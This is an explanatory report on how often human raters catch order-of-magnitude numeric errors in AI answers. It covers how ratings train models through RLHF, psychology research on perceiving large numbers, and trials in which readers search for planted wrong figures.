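# Order-of-magnitude errors in human feedback on AI answers

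## What a magnitude error is and how ratings train a model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. The people who make these judgements, usually for pay, are called raters. Raters weigh many things at once, including whether an answer addresses the question and whether it is clear, complete and true. Occasionally a dose, budget or engineering figure in an answer is wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. If raters mark such answers down, the model can learn to avoid the mistake. Otherwise, it may learn nothing about the mistake, or learn that such answers are acceptable.

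Views differ on how likely raters are to catch an error of this size. One view is that huge errors are the easiest to see, so raters are much more likely to miss a small error than a thousandfold one. The other is that most readers do not check numbers at all, so they are as likely to miss a figure that is a thousand times too large as one that is off by 2%.

### Three wrong answers

These three invented answers each contain a magnitude error. A parent asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a child who weighs 12 kg. The dose is 180 mg at 15 mg per kilogram, but the model answers 1,800 mg. A reader asks about the cost of a government programme, which is $750 million, and the model answers $750 billion. A student asks for the yield strength of structural steel, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently. A common grade yields at 250 megapascals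 (MPa), but the model answers 250 kilopascals (kPa), roughly the pressure in a car tyre.

A single wrong character, such as an extra zero, a "b" for an "m", or a "k" for an "M", can make a large practical difference. In a country of 50 million people, the programme costs $15 a head by the correct figure and $15,000 a head by the wrong one.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. The convenient way to measure an error of this kind is to divide the stated value by the true one and take the base-10 logarithm, which is the power to which ten must be raised to give that ratio:

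error = log10(stated value ÷ true value)

| Quantity | True value | Stated value | Stated ÷ true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol for a 12 kg child | 180 mg | 1,800 mg | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of the programme | $750 million | $750 billion | 1,000 | 3 |
| Yield strength of structural steel | 250 MPa | 250 kPa | 0.001 | −3 |

A correct figure has an error of 0, and the sign of the error shows whether a figure is too high or too low. On the logarithmic scale, a figure a thousand times too large and one a thousandth of the right size are equally far from the truth. Percentages would be lopsided, because the programme figure is 99,900% too high while the steel figure is only 99.9% too low, and no positive figure can be more than 100% too low.

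A magnitude error is a stated quantity that is wrong by a factor of about ten or more in either direction, which means an error of about 1 or above, or −1 or below, on the logarithmic scale. The cut-off is a convention that varies between researchers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses the same logarithmic measure for rough estimates. It counts an answer as right to the order of magnitude if the error is within 0.5 of zero, a factor of about three, and as catastrophic only if the error is beyond 2, a factor of a hundred. That threshold suits rough estimates but would be a poor rule for medicine, where the paracetamol answer would not count as catastrophic even though ten times the dose can damage a child's liver.

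An error can also be dangerous without reaching a factor of ten. Alomair (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition*, asked free chatbots in June 2026 to plan intravenous feeding for ten simulated intensive-care patients. Where the plans specified potassium, the median amount was twice what a pharmacist would have given, an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Alomair judged that 7 of the 30 plans contained a potentially life-threatening mistake. Evidence about magnitude errors therefore covers only some of the ways a number can be wrong, and in medicine perhaps not the most common ones.

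### What a rater would need in order to see the error

An answer sometimes contains everything a reader needs to find the mistake. If the model writes "15 mg per kg × 12 kg = 1,800 mg", anyone who repeats the multiplication will catch the error. If it splits the $750 billion into five yearly payments of $150 million, the payments do not add up to the total. But "structural steel yields at 250 kPa", on its own, contains no inconsistency, so a reader has to know something about steel or look it up to tell that it is false.

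One real answer contained both kinds of error. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys (*User Beware*, 2026). For a 10 kg toddler, Claude once recommended a continuous drip of 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, which it restated as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing the daily dose by 10 kg and by 24 hours gives 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour, so a reader could have found from the reply alone that the hourly rate was ten times too high. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that the daily dose was also wrong, at 32 to 40 mg per kilogram when the clinicians' reading of the literature supported 80 to 120. Hambrick and colleagues add that the equations in such a reply can look quite convincing to somebody reading quickly.

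Engineers who review calculations make much the same separation. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026), a benchmark on the heat shielding of very fast aircraft and spacecraft, uses a marking scheme modelled on how an engineer checks a junior colleague's work. Its headings include dimensional consistency, meaning that the units work out through the whole calculation, and physical plausibility, meaning that a real object could have such a value. A patient layman could check much of the dimensional consistency from the written calculation, but judging physical plausibility takes experience.

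Suppose a rater sees two answers about the feverish child and picks the one with the 1,800 mg dose. This could happen in three ways that have little in common.

The rater may have missed the error because their attention was on something else, even though everything they needed to catch it was on the page or was something they already knew. People who know what a billion is can still read the word and move on without checking it.

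The rater may instead have noticed the error and given it little weight. Somebody who spots "kPa" in the steel answer may take it for a typo and still prefer that answer because it better explains why steel yields. That is a defensible judgement of the explanation, but a bad one for a student who copies the number into a design.

Alternatively, the rater may have had no way to know that the dose was wrong. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for clinical AI, explains that children's doses depend on weight, age and maturity, and that doctors often have to extrapolate them from research on adults. A rater who has no dosing table, and knows only that a packet of adult tablets gives a dose of up to 1,000 mg, has to guess and might or might not find 1,800 mg a bit high for a toddler.

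The rater's choice looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More careful reading helps a rater who did not notice the error, but not one who could not have known about it. A rule that an answer with a wrong dose always loses would correct the choice of a rater who saw the error but didn't think it mattered. Evidence about raters also has to be sorted by which of these cases it covers. Trials with planted errors, for instance, mostly measure whether raters notice errors, because participants usually know that their task is to find mistakes.

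### How choices between answers train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings to train a model that can already hold a conversation. The developer has the model answer a question twice, and the answers differ because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next. A rater reads both and picks the better one. Developers often prefer these pairwise comparisons to marks out of ten because some people mark more strictly than others, and choosing between two answers requires no common scale.

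People are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a numerical score. At first the scores mean nothing. The developer runs the reward model on pairs of answers that raters have judged, adjusting its internal settings a little each time so that the answer the rater picked scores higher than the other. (A short formula links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer.) After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

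The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model answers a new question, the reward model scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. This repeats many times, and no person reads most of the answers. The language model therefore moves towards whatever the reward model learned from the raters, including any mistakes.

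Besides RLHF, developers get such signals from AI judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. When a question has a computable result, a program can mark the answer. Human ratings matter most for ordinary prose, such as advice that includes a dose or a budget, where there is no program to check the number.

One comparison conveys very little about a number. Suppose that one answer about the child is warm, well organised and wrong by a factor of ten, and that the other is curt and right. If the rater picks the warm one, the developer learns that it beat the curt one, and usually nothing about why. The reward model is trained on that same result. Over many pairs, it will come to score warmth highly if warm answers keep winning, and it will learn about doses only to the extent that raters' choices depended on them. The three ways of failing therefore do the same harm at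 this stage. Whether the rater missed the error, forgave it or could not have recognised it, it enters the data as a win for the answer that contained it.

Even a perfect rater can't correct an error that both answers contain. If both put the strength of steel at 250 kPa, choosing one over the other does not penalize that figure. Fortuna and Bertalanič's data suggest that such shared errors may be common. They asked 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate, repeating each question roughly 350 times per model. The errors of two answers by the same model to the same question correlated at 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable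 numbers inside a model), and a model probably repeats a bad estimate more consistently than a misplaced decimal point, so answers about doses and unit conversions may well share fewer errors.

### Models still make these errors

Some models still often produce wrong magnitudes. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether a model gives the same answer when a quantity in the question changes form but not value. A program generated 3,600 short word problems with exactly known answers. It then rewrote many of them in one or more of five ways: a decimal became a fraction, a decimal became a percentage, a plain number went into scientific notation, a digit became a word, or a length or volume moved to a smaller unit, such as metres to centimetres. Each kind of rewriting covered 1,000 problems, for a total of 8,600 prompts. A fixed program marked the answers, allowing for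 harmless differences in format.

The test covered five open-weight systems: Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters at two levels of compression, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. They got between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems right in the original wording. When the units were converted, four of the systems still scored 97% or better, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9% on the same 1,000 problems.

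Of the model's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres but then wrote "3630 meters" as its final answer, where 36.3 was right. Atta-Duncan considers the pattern consistent with a model that reports the count of small units as if it were a count of large ones, though the output cannot prove what happened inside the model. An automatic check of the answer's format would have accepted "3630 meters", but a rater could have rejected it after reading the line above.

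These are small or mid-sized systems, and Atta-Duncan ran all of them without reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, except GPT-OSS-20B, which used its lowest reasoning setting. Half of Mistral's replies to the converted problems were 11 tokens long or shorter (a token is a word or a piece of one), which leaves almost no room for working. The errors were also unevenly spread, with problems about repeated lengths and fractions of a tank producing 253 of the 265 power-of-ten errors and problems that added two volumes producing none. A rate of one in four would therefore be far too high an estimate for chatbots in general.

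Models make similar errors on financial questions. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) records one by a model of about 35 billion parameters, which converted a sum of Chinese money into units of 10,000 yuan and got −1936.82 instead of −19368.16. In a worked example from *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026), which is closer to the $750 billion programme, the model copied a company's revenue correctly but dropped the "in millions" that went with it, so its answer was off by a factor of 1,000. Both are single examples and don't show how often such errors occur.

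The strongest models have nearly stopped making magnitude errors, at least in calculations where the question supplies every input. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) gave 12 models medical physics calculations in October 2026, such as finding the radiation dose that a treatment beam delivers. The models had one attempt at each and no calculator. The best four, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 99.3% and 100%. The grader marked nine of their 2,100 answers wrong, but Nusrat attributed four of these to faulty questions. Of the five real errors, three were misplaced decimal points that made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 0.07499 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) instead of 0.7499. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 6.828 instead of 0.6828 and, in another problem, 13.32 instead of 1.332. Claude Fable 5.1, which was not among the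 best four, made the same error on that last problem.

Three slips in 2,100 answers is one in 700. A rater who judged 50 such calculations a day would see one about every three working weeks. Five errors are too few to establish that magnitude errors make up most of what the best models still get wrong, but they show that these models still make tenfold errors after most other errors have disappeared.

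For drug doses, there is less evidence on current frontier models. When Hambrick and colleagues asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the highest recommended daily dose was as much as eleven times the lowest (a 1,000% variation by their definition). If a single dose was right, at least one of those two recommendations was off by a factor of more than three. But these were free chatbots from mid-2025, and the questions were hard enough that experts themselves often give a range. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a more recent test, asks yes-or-no questions about over-the-counter medicines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got only 54.8% of them right, and answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. Because the answers are only yes or no, the score doesn't measure how often the model would write 1,800 mg instead of 180 mg.

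## Laboratory studies of how people perceive large numbers

A reader who sees $750 billion where $750 million belongs can object only if they notice how different the two amounts are. Psychologists have studied how people perceive the size of numbers by showing them groups of objects, having them mark positions on a line, and asking their opinion of public programmes with various costs. No participants were asked to find a wrong figure, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about raters. They do suggest that a thousandfold difference often doesn't look very big to an ordinary reader.

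### Ratios and noise

Most people can tell which of two groups is larger without counting. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who glimpses a picture of 50 apples and then one of 30 can usually tell that the first had more. The judgement is harder with 40 and 30, and nearly impossible with 35 and 30. The difficulty depends on the ratio, so 100 against 60 is as hard as 50 against 30. People's impressions of a quantity are approximate and vary more as the quantity grows. Guesses about 4 dots stay close to 4, while 50 objects may look like 30 on one occasion and 70 on another.

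A simple model of this is that the mind registers the logarithm of a number, plus some random noise. The perceived distance between two numbers a and b is then

distance = log10(a) − log10(b) = log10(a ÷ b)

which depends only on their ratio. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, give the example of $2 and $4, which seem further apart than $1,002 and $1,004 although both gaps are $2. On the logarithmic scale the first pair is 0.3 apart and the second less than 0.001. Psychologists call such a scale compressed, because it squeezes large numbers together. (A model with evenly spaced numbers, and noise that grows in proportion to their size, makes much the same predictions about comparisons.)

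Compression alone is closer to a reason for people to notice magnitude errors than a reason to miss them. The same formula measures a magnitude error, with the stated value as a and the true value as b. A thousandfold error is therefore 3 units long whether it turns $2 into $2,000 or $750 million into $750 billion. By high school, people can tell apart groups whose sizes are in a ratio of 7 to 8, a distance of about 0.06. If people perceived written figures the way they perceive groups of objects, even a tenfold error would be about 17 times as large as a gap they can see, and huge errors would be the easiest to notice.

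Readers have to judge the size of "750 billion apples" from the digits "750" and the word "billion", without seeing the apples, and many people do this badly.

### Where a million belongs

Researchers usually test this skill by giving participants a blank line with a number at each end and asking them to mark where another number belongs. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) gave adults a line that ran from 1 thousand to 1 billion and asked them to place numbers including 1 million.

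On a number line from 1 thousand to 1 billion, 1 million belongs about 0.1% of the way along, almost at the left-hand end, because there are a thousand millions in a billion. This is the linear reading, which is correct. Someone using a logarithmic scale would put 1 million exactly halfway, because it is a thousand times the number at one end and a thousandth of the number at the other. Someone who treats "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced steps would also put it halfway. This segmented reading differs from the logarithmic one because it spaces the numbers between the steps evenly, so researchers have to look at where people place other numbers to tell the two apart.

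| Number to place | Linear (correct) | Logarithmic | Segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 280 million | 28% | 91% | 64% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

(Percentages give the distance from the left-hand end.)

Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, an article on Landy's research, reports that about half of the participants in Landy, Silbert and Goldin's two experiments did well and about 35% gave segmented answers, but cautions that the samples were not huge. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-Based Classroom Exercise* (Guay, Chandler and colleagues, 2016) found that 40% of participants consistently placed numbers too far to the right. Landy is a co-author of that paper too, so the difference probably reflects how the group was defined. On either figure, a large minority of adults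 put 1 million near where 500 million belongs.

These people were generally good at comparing numbers with the same scale word, such as 2 million and 800 million. But many treated 980 million and 2 billion, which have different scale words, as nearly identical. Writing out all the zeros did not help them.

The segmented pattern suggests that errors of the same ratio can look different in size, though nobody has tested this with magnitude errors. For a reader who spaces thousand, million, billion and trillion evenly, a model that writes $9.8 billion instead of $980 million makes a tenfold error that moves the figure by only 1% of the reader's scale. Writing $300 million instead of $30 million, also a tenfold error, moves it by 9%. Writing $750 billion instead of $750 million moves it by a third of the scale. This reader could tell the two prices of the programme apart, but would see the thousandfold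 difference between them as a single step.

In *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (2017), Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar found that scale words influence more people than the 2013 experiments had suggested. They looked for jumps in where people placed numbers, and in how long they took, near the points where the scale word changes. Most or all participants showed these jumps, including those who placed numbers accurately. Accurate participants exaggerated the contrasts between numbers that shared a word, whereas inaccurate participants pulled their answers towards the middle of the word's range. Almost everybody therefore seems to sort large numbers by their scale words, and the 35–40% is better read as the share of people who make large errors as a result.

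Guay and colleagues gave 52 students at the University of Richmond a five-foot string, told them that a billion bacteria would fit along it side by side, and asked them to colour the length that a million bacteria would cover. The correct length is about 1.5 millimetres. On average, the students coloured 9.74% of the string, or nearly 15 centimetres, which is almost a hundred times the correct length.

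The students also read excerpts from political news and rated how much a spending cut would affect the budget, for instance $58 billion off a deficit of $1.33 trillion. Among those whose number-line answers were off by more than a fifth of the line, 30% called a cut of about 5% "large" or "huge", compared with fewer than 10% of the more accurate students. The correlation between the two tasks was modest, at 0.30.

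Half the students then took a ten-minute lesson with the string, while the other half watched an unrelated video. Both groups placed numbers on the line more accurately on their second try, and the lesson gave no significant extra advantage. But only the students who took the lesson changed their ratings of spending cuts, which fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The others had apparently worked out for themselves where a million belongs on the line, but did not apply this to the spending cuts. If so, a rater could pass a quiz on millions and billions and still miss one written in place of the other in an answer about a budget.

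### Doubts about the number line

People may misplace a number on a line because they misunderstand the symbols, so a misplaced mark does not prove that their sense of size is compressed. In *Straightening Up*, Matthews and Chesney (2011) deliberately produced logarithmic-looking answers in students who were capable of linear ones. They tested 67 undergraduates at the University of Notre Dame and labelled the right-hand end of some lines 0.999 × 10^4.5. That is about 31,600, but most people in pilot tests had taken it for roughly 10,000.

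With this label, a logarithmic curve fitted the students' placements of ordinary numbers about as well as a straight line did. They spread out the numbers below 10,000 and squeezed the rest into the end of the line. When the label read 31,623 instead, their placements of the same numbers were almost perfectly linear. A single slide showing where 16,000 belonged also made their placements on the confusing line more linear. Matthews and Chesney conclude that errors of this kind can come from not knowing what a symbol stands for.

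Specialists still disagree about which account is right in general. In *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation*, Qin, Kim and Opfer (2024) compared the competing models and favoured a shift from a logarithmic to a linear scale. But a rater who reads "250 kPa" may be in the same position as Matthews and Chesney's students. The difficulty would then be the unfamiliar unit, and one reference point, such as the pressure in a car tyre, might be enough to fix it.

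*Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* (Kreis, Groß and Pachur, 2024) reports an experiment in which large numbers caused no extra trouble. 303 German speakers placed numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000, and another 289 placed numbers on a line from 0 to 100 million. Typical errors were 6% of the number's value in the first group and 7% in the second. The large numbers were the small ones multiplied by 100,000, so Kreis and colleagues suspect that participants may have mentally crossed out the final zeros. They also point out that their line stopped well short of a billion. Another likely reason is that 38 of the 40 numbers were in the millions, so participants rarely had to move from one scale word to another, which is where Landy's participants went wrong.

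Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019), in a conference poster titled *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, report something close to the reverse of the segmented pattern. They asked people how many rubbish bins it would take to hold quantities of marbles ranging from 20,000 to 4 billion. Participants distinguished between orders of magnitude, but not between values within the same order. That ability would help people detect magnitude errors. The result is hard to weigh because the poster's summary omits the number of participants and the effect size, but filling bins may well give people a sense of quantity that a blank line does not.

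### Judging the price of a programme

Outside the laboratory, people read prices far more often than they mark number lines. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues open their paper with an error by US President Joe Biden, who told an interviewer that an initiative for Central America would cost almost $800 billion. The true figure was $750 million, roughly a thousandth as much. They then report four experiments, each with about 400 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

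In the first experiment, each participant read one statement about relief for the Covid-19 crisis and rated from 0 to 100 how effective the measure would be. Some read about a national package of $100 billion or $2 trillion, and the rest read about a payment of $1,200 or $24,000 to each taxpayer. In both cases, the larger sum is 20 times the smaller one, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The larger sum raised the average rating by about 36 points for the payments to taxpayers and by about 10 points for the national packages.

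A logarithmic scale cannot produce this result, since it makes equal ratios look equally large. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues infer that the mental scale flattens out even faster than a logarithm. People may instead know what $1,200 or $24,000 would do for a household but have little idea what $100 billion would do for an economy. The researchers also acknowledge that the small and large amounts describe different things, because the national package paid for far more than cheques to individuals.

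The next two experiments used questions with objectively right answers. In one, 401 people saw the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked the programmes by cost from memory. Half saw national totals, such as $600 million, and half saw costs per person, such as $2 for the same programme. Of the 28 possible pairs of programmes, participants who saw totals put an average of 17.90 in the right order, compared with 19.22 for those who saw costs per person. Guessing would have produced about 14.

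The researchers repeated the experiment with 399 people to find out whether the smaller numbers had helped only because dollars per person are familiar. This time the unfamiliar unit was the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. Participants who saw prices in domes ranked 19.9 pairs correctly, against 18.3 for those who saw dollars. This is decent evidence that the size of the numeral itself matters. The absolute scores are perhaps more telling than the difference, because people who saw dollars got about a third of the pairs the wrong way round even though the programmes ranged from $20 million to $15 billion (1 to 750 domes).

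Participants could earn a $5 bonus, but only by ranking all eight programmes perfectly, which 34 of the 401 people in the first ranking experiment did. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues take the bonus as a sign that the errors came from how people process numbers and not from lack of effort. The incentive was rather weak, though, because anybody who had lost track of one price had little reason to keep trying.

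The last experiment looks most like a rater's pairwise comparison. Another 399 people saw two programmes at a time, one priced in the millions and the other in the billions, and chose which to fund. In half of the eight pairs, the programmes had the same purpose and effectiveness grade, so price was the only sensible reason to prefer one. Participants who saw national totals chose the cheaper programme 62.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% for those who saw costs per person.

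Most of the remaining 37% must have had causes other than the word "billion", because people still chose the more expensive programme 31% of the time when they saw costs per person, a drop of only 6.5 percentage points. Some may have taken a high price as a sign of quality, and in the pairs that differed in other ways the more expensive programme could be a reasonable choice. Participants who did worse on an attention check also chose the cheaper programme less often.

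In an accounting experiment reported in *Too Big to Comprehend?*, Saiewitz and Piercey (2019) asked people whether they supported a spending proposal that cost either $718 million or $718 billion. The proposal was hypothetical and included job training, unemployment benefits and infrastructure, as they explain in The Conversation's *Support for Biden's $1.9 trillion coronavirus relief package may not be as broad as it seems*. Support was no different at the two prices, even though one was a thousand times the other. Other participants saw the same sums per household, as $5.74 or $5,744, and their support did depend on the cost.

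The two prices differ by the same single letter as the right and wrong answers about the $750 million programme. Changing that letter had no detectable effect on people's opinions of the proposal.

### From voters to raters

If a rater reacted to the $750 billion answer as these participants did to the $718 billion proposal, they would read the figure, and perhaps even understand it, but it would not change their opinion of the answer. They would not necessarily believe the figure. Saiewitz and Piercey did not ask whether the price was plausible, and the proposal was invented, so it had no true price. Someone who supported it at either cost might still have said, if asked, that $718 billion was far too much for such a programme. The experiment shows that a number's size can have little effect on a judgement of something else, which is a real risk when a rater judges a whole answer. It does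 not show whether people can pick out a wrong number when that is their task, which trials with planted errors could test.

The spending experiments may understate how well ordinary people could recognise a magnitude error if they stopped to think. Before the number-line task, Kreis and colleagues asked participants to estimate the populations of several dozen countries. People took seven or eight seconds over each one. The typical error was about 0.35 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.3, after the researchers removed a few participants with extreme errors. For a rater with a guess that good, a figure ten times too high would usually be between 4 and 23 times their own guess, and a figure a thousand times too high would look absurd. But the rater would have to make the guess and then trust it over a fluent answer, whereas the participants had no such answer in front of them.

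Raters also differ from these participants in what they know. The spending experiments used members of the public, who may represent people hired online to judge everyday answers fairly well, but may poorly represent the doctors and engineers hired for technical questions. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues measured numeracy (skill with mathematics and probability) with a 13-question test that included two questions about millions and billions. More numerate participants ranked programmes more accurately and chose the cheaper one more often. A developer could therefore expect somewhat better judgements from numerate raters, though the experiments do not show that numeracy eliminates errors.

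Knowledge of the subject may matter more than skill with the number line. In Kreis and colleagues' larger experiment, how often people had engaged with the topic of country populations predicted the accuracy of their estimates about four times as strongly as their number-line skill did (absolute standardised coefficients of 0.17 and 0.04). Both effects were small, and the measure of knowledge was a single self-report question. Still, the result fits what specialists report. Priyamvada Natarajan, an astrophysicist at Yale who works on black holes, told Nautilus that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the sun than of an ounce. That sense comes from years of comparing black holes, and there is no reason to think it would help her judge the price of a government programme.

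The effects of rescaling are too small to support a general theory of why raters miss errors. Smaller numerals improved the rankings by about one and a half pairs in 28. Raters may find an error in a national total easier to see if they divide the total by the population, but trials of remedies would need to test whether such aids work for raters.

### Milligrams and micrograms

None of these experiments tested the small units in which doses are usually given. The nearest evidence is about science teaching. Resnick, Newcombe and Shipley (2016), in *Dealing with Big Numbers*, cite research in which students struggled to compare the sizes of very small things, and even those who had chosen science or engineering degrees had difficulty with magnitudes beyond human perception. That research concerns physical size, so it does not establish whether a reader can tell that a dose in milligrams should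 have been in micrograms.

An experiment by Resnick and colleagues suggests that the findings about money may not apply to other quantities. They trained 80 undergraduates on time spans of up to 4.6 billion years and distances of up to 4.8 billion miles. The training also improved estimates of bare numbers, so some of the skill is general. But performance differed across time, distance and bare numbers in ways that suggested people divide each into different categories. A reader's sense of "billion" may therefore be a poor predictor of their sense of "micro".

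Writing "50 milligrams" for "50 micrograms" is a thousandfold error that leaves the digits unchanged, like writing "billion" for "million". If people treat microgram, milligram and gram as evenly spaced steps, 900 micrograms and 2 milligrams should look almost the same to them. A researcher could test this with the same blank line, because 1 milligram falls at the same point between 1 microgram and 1 gram as 1 million does between 1 thousand and 1 billion.

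## Trials in which people look for planted errors

In trials with planted errors, unlike in the perception experiments, experimenters ask participants to find wrong figures. The experimenters change some of the figures, record the changes, and count how many of them participants find. They can also count false alarms, in which participants flag figures that were not changed.

*Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities* (Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing the effect of error size. The researchers tested people on part of BeNEDect, a set of 10,000 texts they built to measure how well language models spot wrong numbers. Most of the other evidence comes from hospital simulations in which nurses handle drugs with mistakes in the order or the preparation. Those trials involve doses and trained checkers,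 but they provide little evidence on whether bigger errors are easier to catch.

### How BeNEDect plants its errors

Sakamoto and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from each of five sources: news headlines, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, general reading passages and tweets about finance. A program then changed one randomly chosen number in a copy of each passage, which gave them 5,000 passages with a wrong number and 5,000 without.

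The program changed a number by adding or subtracting an amount between 0.1 and 1,000, multiplying by one of 14 factors from 0.001 to 1,000 (0 and −1 were also on the list), or swapping in a number from another passage of the same kind, as a copying mistake might. The multiplications imitate misplaced decimal points and confused units, the mistakes behind the 1,800 mg dose and the 250 kPa steel. Six of the 14 factors change a number at least tenfold, and they produced about a seventh of the errors if the program used its three methods equally often. Some additions and swaps would also have been that large, but BeNEDect's overall scores mostly reflect other mistakes.

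Eleven graduate students and researchers in language processing then sorted 1,500 of the errors by what a reader would need to recognise them. They knew which number was wrong and could not search the internet.

| Class | How a reader could tell | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type error | The number is of an impossible kind | "March 3.5" | 33.8% |
| Anomaly | The number is far outside the usual range | A man 30.6 metres tall | 16.9% |
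| Error in numerical relationships | It conflicts with other numbers in the passage | Partners who split profits 80% and 30% | 13.1% |
| Factual error | A student might know the exact value | A spider with 9 limbs | 4.6% |
| Undetectable | The sorters saw no way to tell | | 31.6% |

A reader with some idea of what such programmes cost would recognise the $750 billion figure as an anomaly. The meropenem answer gave daily and hourly rates that were inconsistent with each other, which is an error in numerical relationships. Most people would be unable to detect the error in 250 kPa for steel.

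### What people caught

The same group of students and researchers judged 600 randomly chosen items. Like the models, they had to say whether one particular number in the passage was wrong. They were correct 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People caught about 190 of some 300 wrong numbers (64%) and raised a false alarm on 7% of the correct ones. Of all 600 items, 31.7% were errors that people caught, 18.2% were errors they missed, 3.5% were false alarms and 46.6% were correct numbers they accepted. The paper calls the missed errors "true negatives", a term that normally means correct items a checker accepts.

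People missed more than a third of the errors, but the sorters had judged almost a third to be undetectable even when they knew where the error was. People caught between 5% and 15% of these undetectable errors, depending on the source. From these figures, they seem to have caught nearly nine in ten of the detectable errors, and undetectable errors made up about three quarters of their misses. This is a rough estimate, since it combines two samples. It suggests that people who know which number to examine, and have the knowledge to judge it, usually judge it correctly.

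BeNEDect therefore mostly measures whether a reader knows enough to tell that a number is wrong. It can hardly measure inattention, because the question points the reader to the number.

Participants' knowledge of the subject also explains much of the variation between sources. They knew little about finance and did badly on the financial tweets, where the sorters had classed 49.4% of the errors as undetectable. Participants beat GPT-4 on scientific papers, which they knew best. A reader from outside the field would presumably have been unable to detect many of those errors.

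GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version), the best of the models, was slightly less accurate overall than people but caught more of the errors.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers marked as wrong | 64% | 74% |
| Correct numbers marked as wrong | 7% | 26% |
| All judgements that were right | 78.3% | 73.8% |

A checker can raise their detection rate simply by objecting more often. Psychologists separate this readiness to object from the ability to tell right from wrong with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

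d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Anyone who guesses gets a d′ of 0, no matter how often they object. The rates above give a d′ of about 1.8 for people and 1.3 for GPT-4, so people were better at telling wrong numbers from right ones. But people were more reluctant than GPT-4 to call a number wrong, and objected to 35% of the items when half contained an error.

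GPT-4 Turbo is almost three years old, so its score doesn't show what an AI judge could do in late 2026. Its results on the Wikipedia passages may still matter for AI judges, though. It flagged 54.8% of the errors that the sorters had called undetectable, whereas people flagged 8.6%. Some of those flags must have been lucky, given how often it objected to correct numbers, but Sakamoto and colleagues suspect it may have seen the original passages in training. A model that has memorized the right figure can catch an error that careful reading would not reveal.

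### Large errors and odd-looking numbers

Sakamoto and colleagues also compared detection rates across the different ways of changing a number. The table shows some of these changes in an invented sentence about a dinner with 12 guests. Its error column uses the logarithmic scale.

| Change | Guests | Error | How well people detected such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1,000 | 12,000 | 3 | Well |
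| × 100 | 1,200 | 2 | Well |
| × 10 | 120 | 1 | Listed in neither group |
| × 2 | 24 | 0.3 | Badly |
| + 1 | 13 | 0.03 | Badly |
| + 0.1 | 12.1 | 0.004 | Well |
| × 0.5 | 6 | −0.3 | Badly |
| × 0.1 | 1.2 | −1 | Listed in neither group |
| × 0.01 | 0.12 | −2 | Well |
| × 0.001 | 0.012 | −3 | Well |

The top four rows are the best direct evidence that huge errors are the easiest to see. Multiplying a whole number by 100 or 1,000 leaves a whole number, so people probably recognised these errors by their size. Doubling a whole number also leaves a whole number, and people often missed those errors.

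Decimals, rather than size, may explain why the bottom rows seem to show the same pattern in the other direction. People were also good at catching errors like 12.1 guests, which is off by less than 1% but is impossible because nobody can invite a tenth of a guest. A thousandth of 12 is also a decimal, so a reader could reject 0.012 guests without considering its size. Between 67% and 97% of the numbers in the five sources were whole, so readers had many chances to use this clue. The error classes can't be used to separate the two explanations, because the rules put an error that was both an impossible kind of number and an implausible size into the "type error" class.

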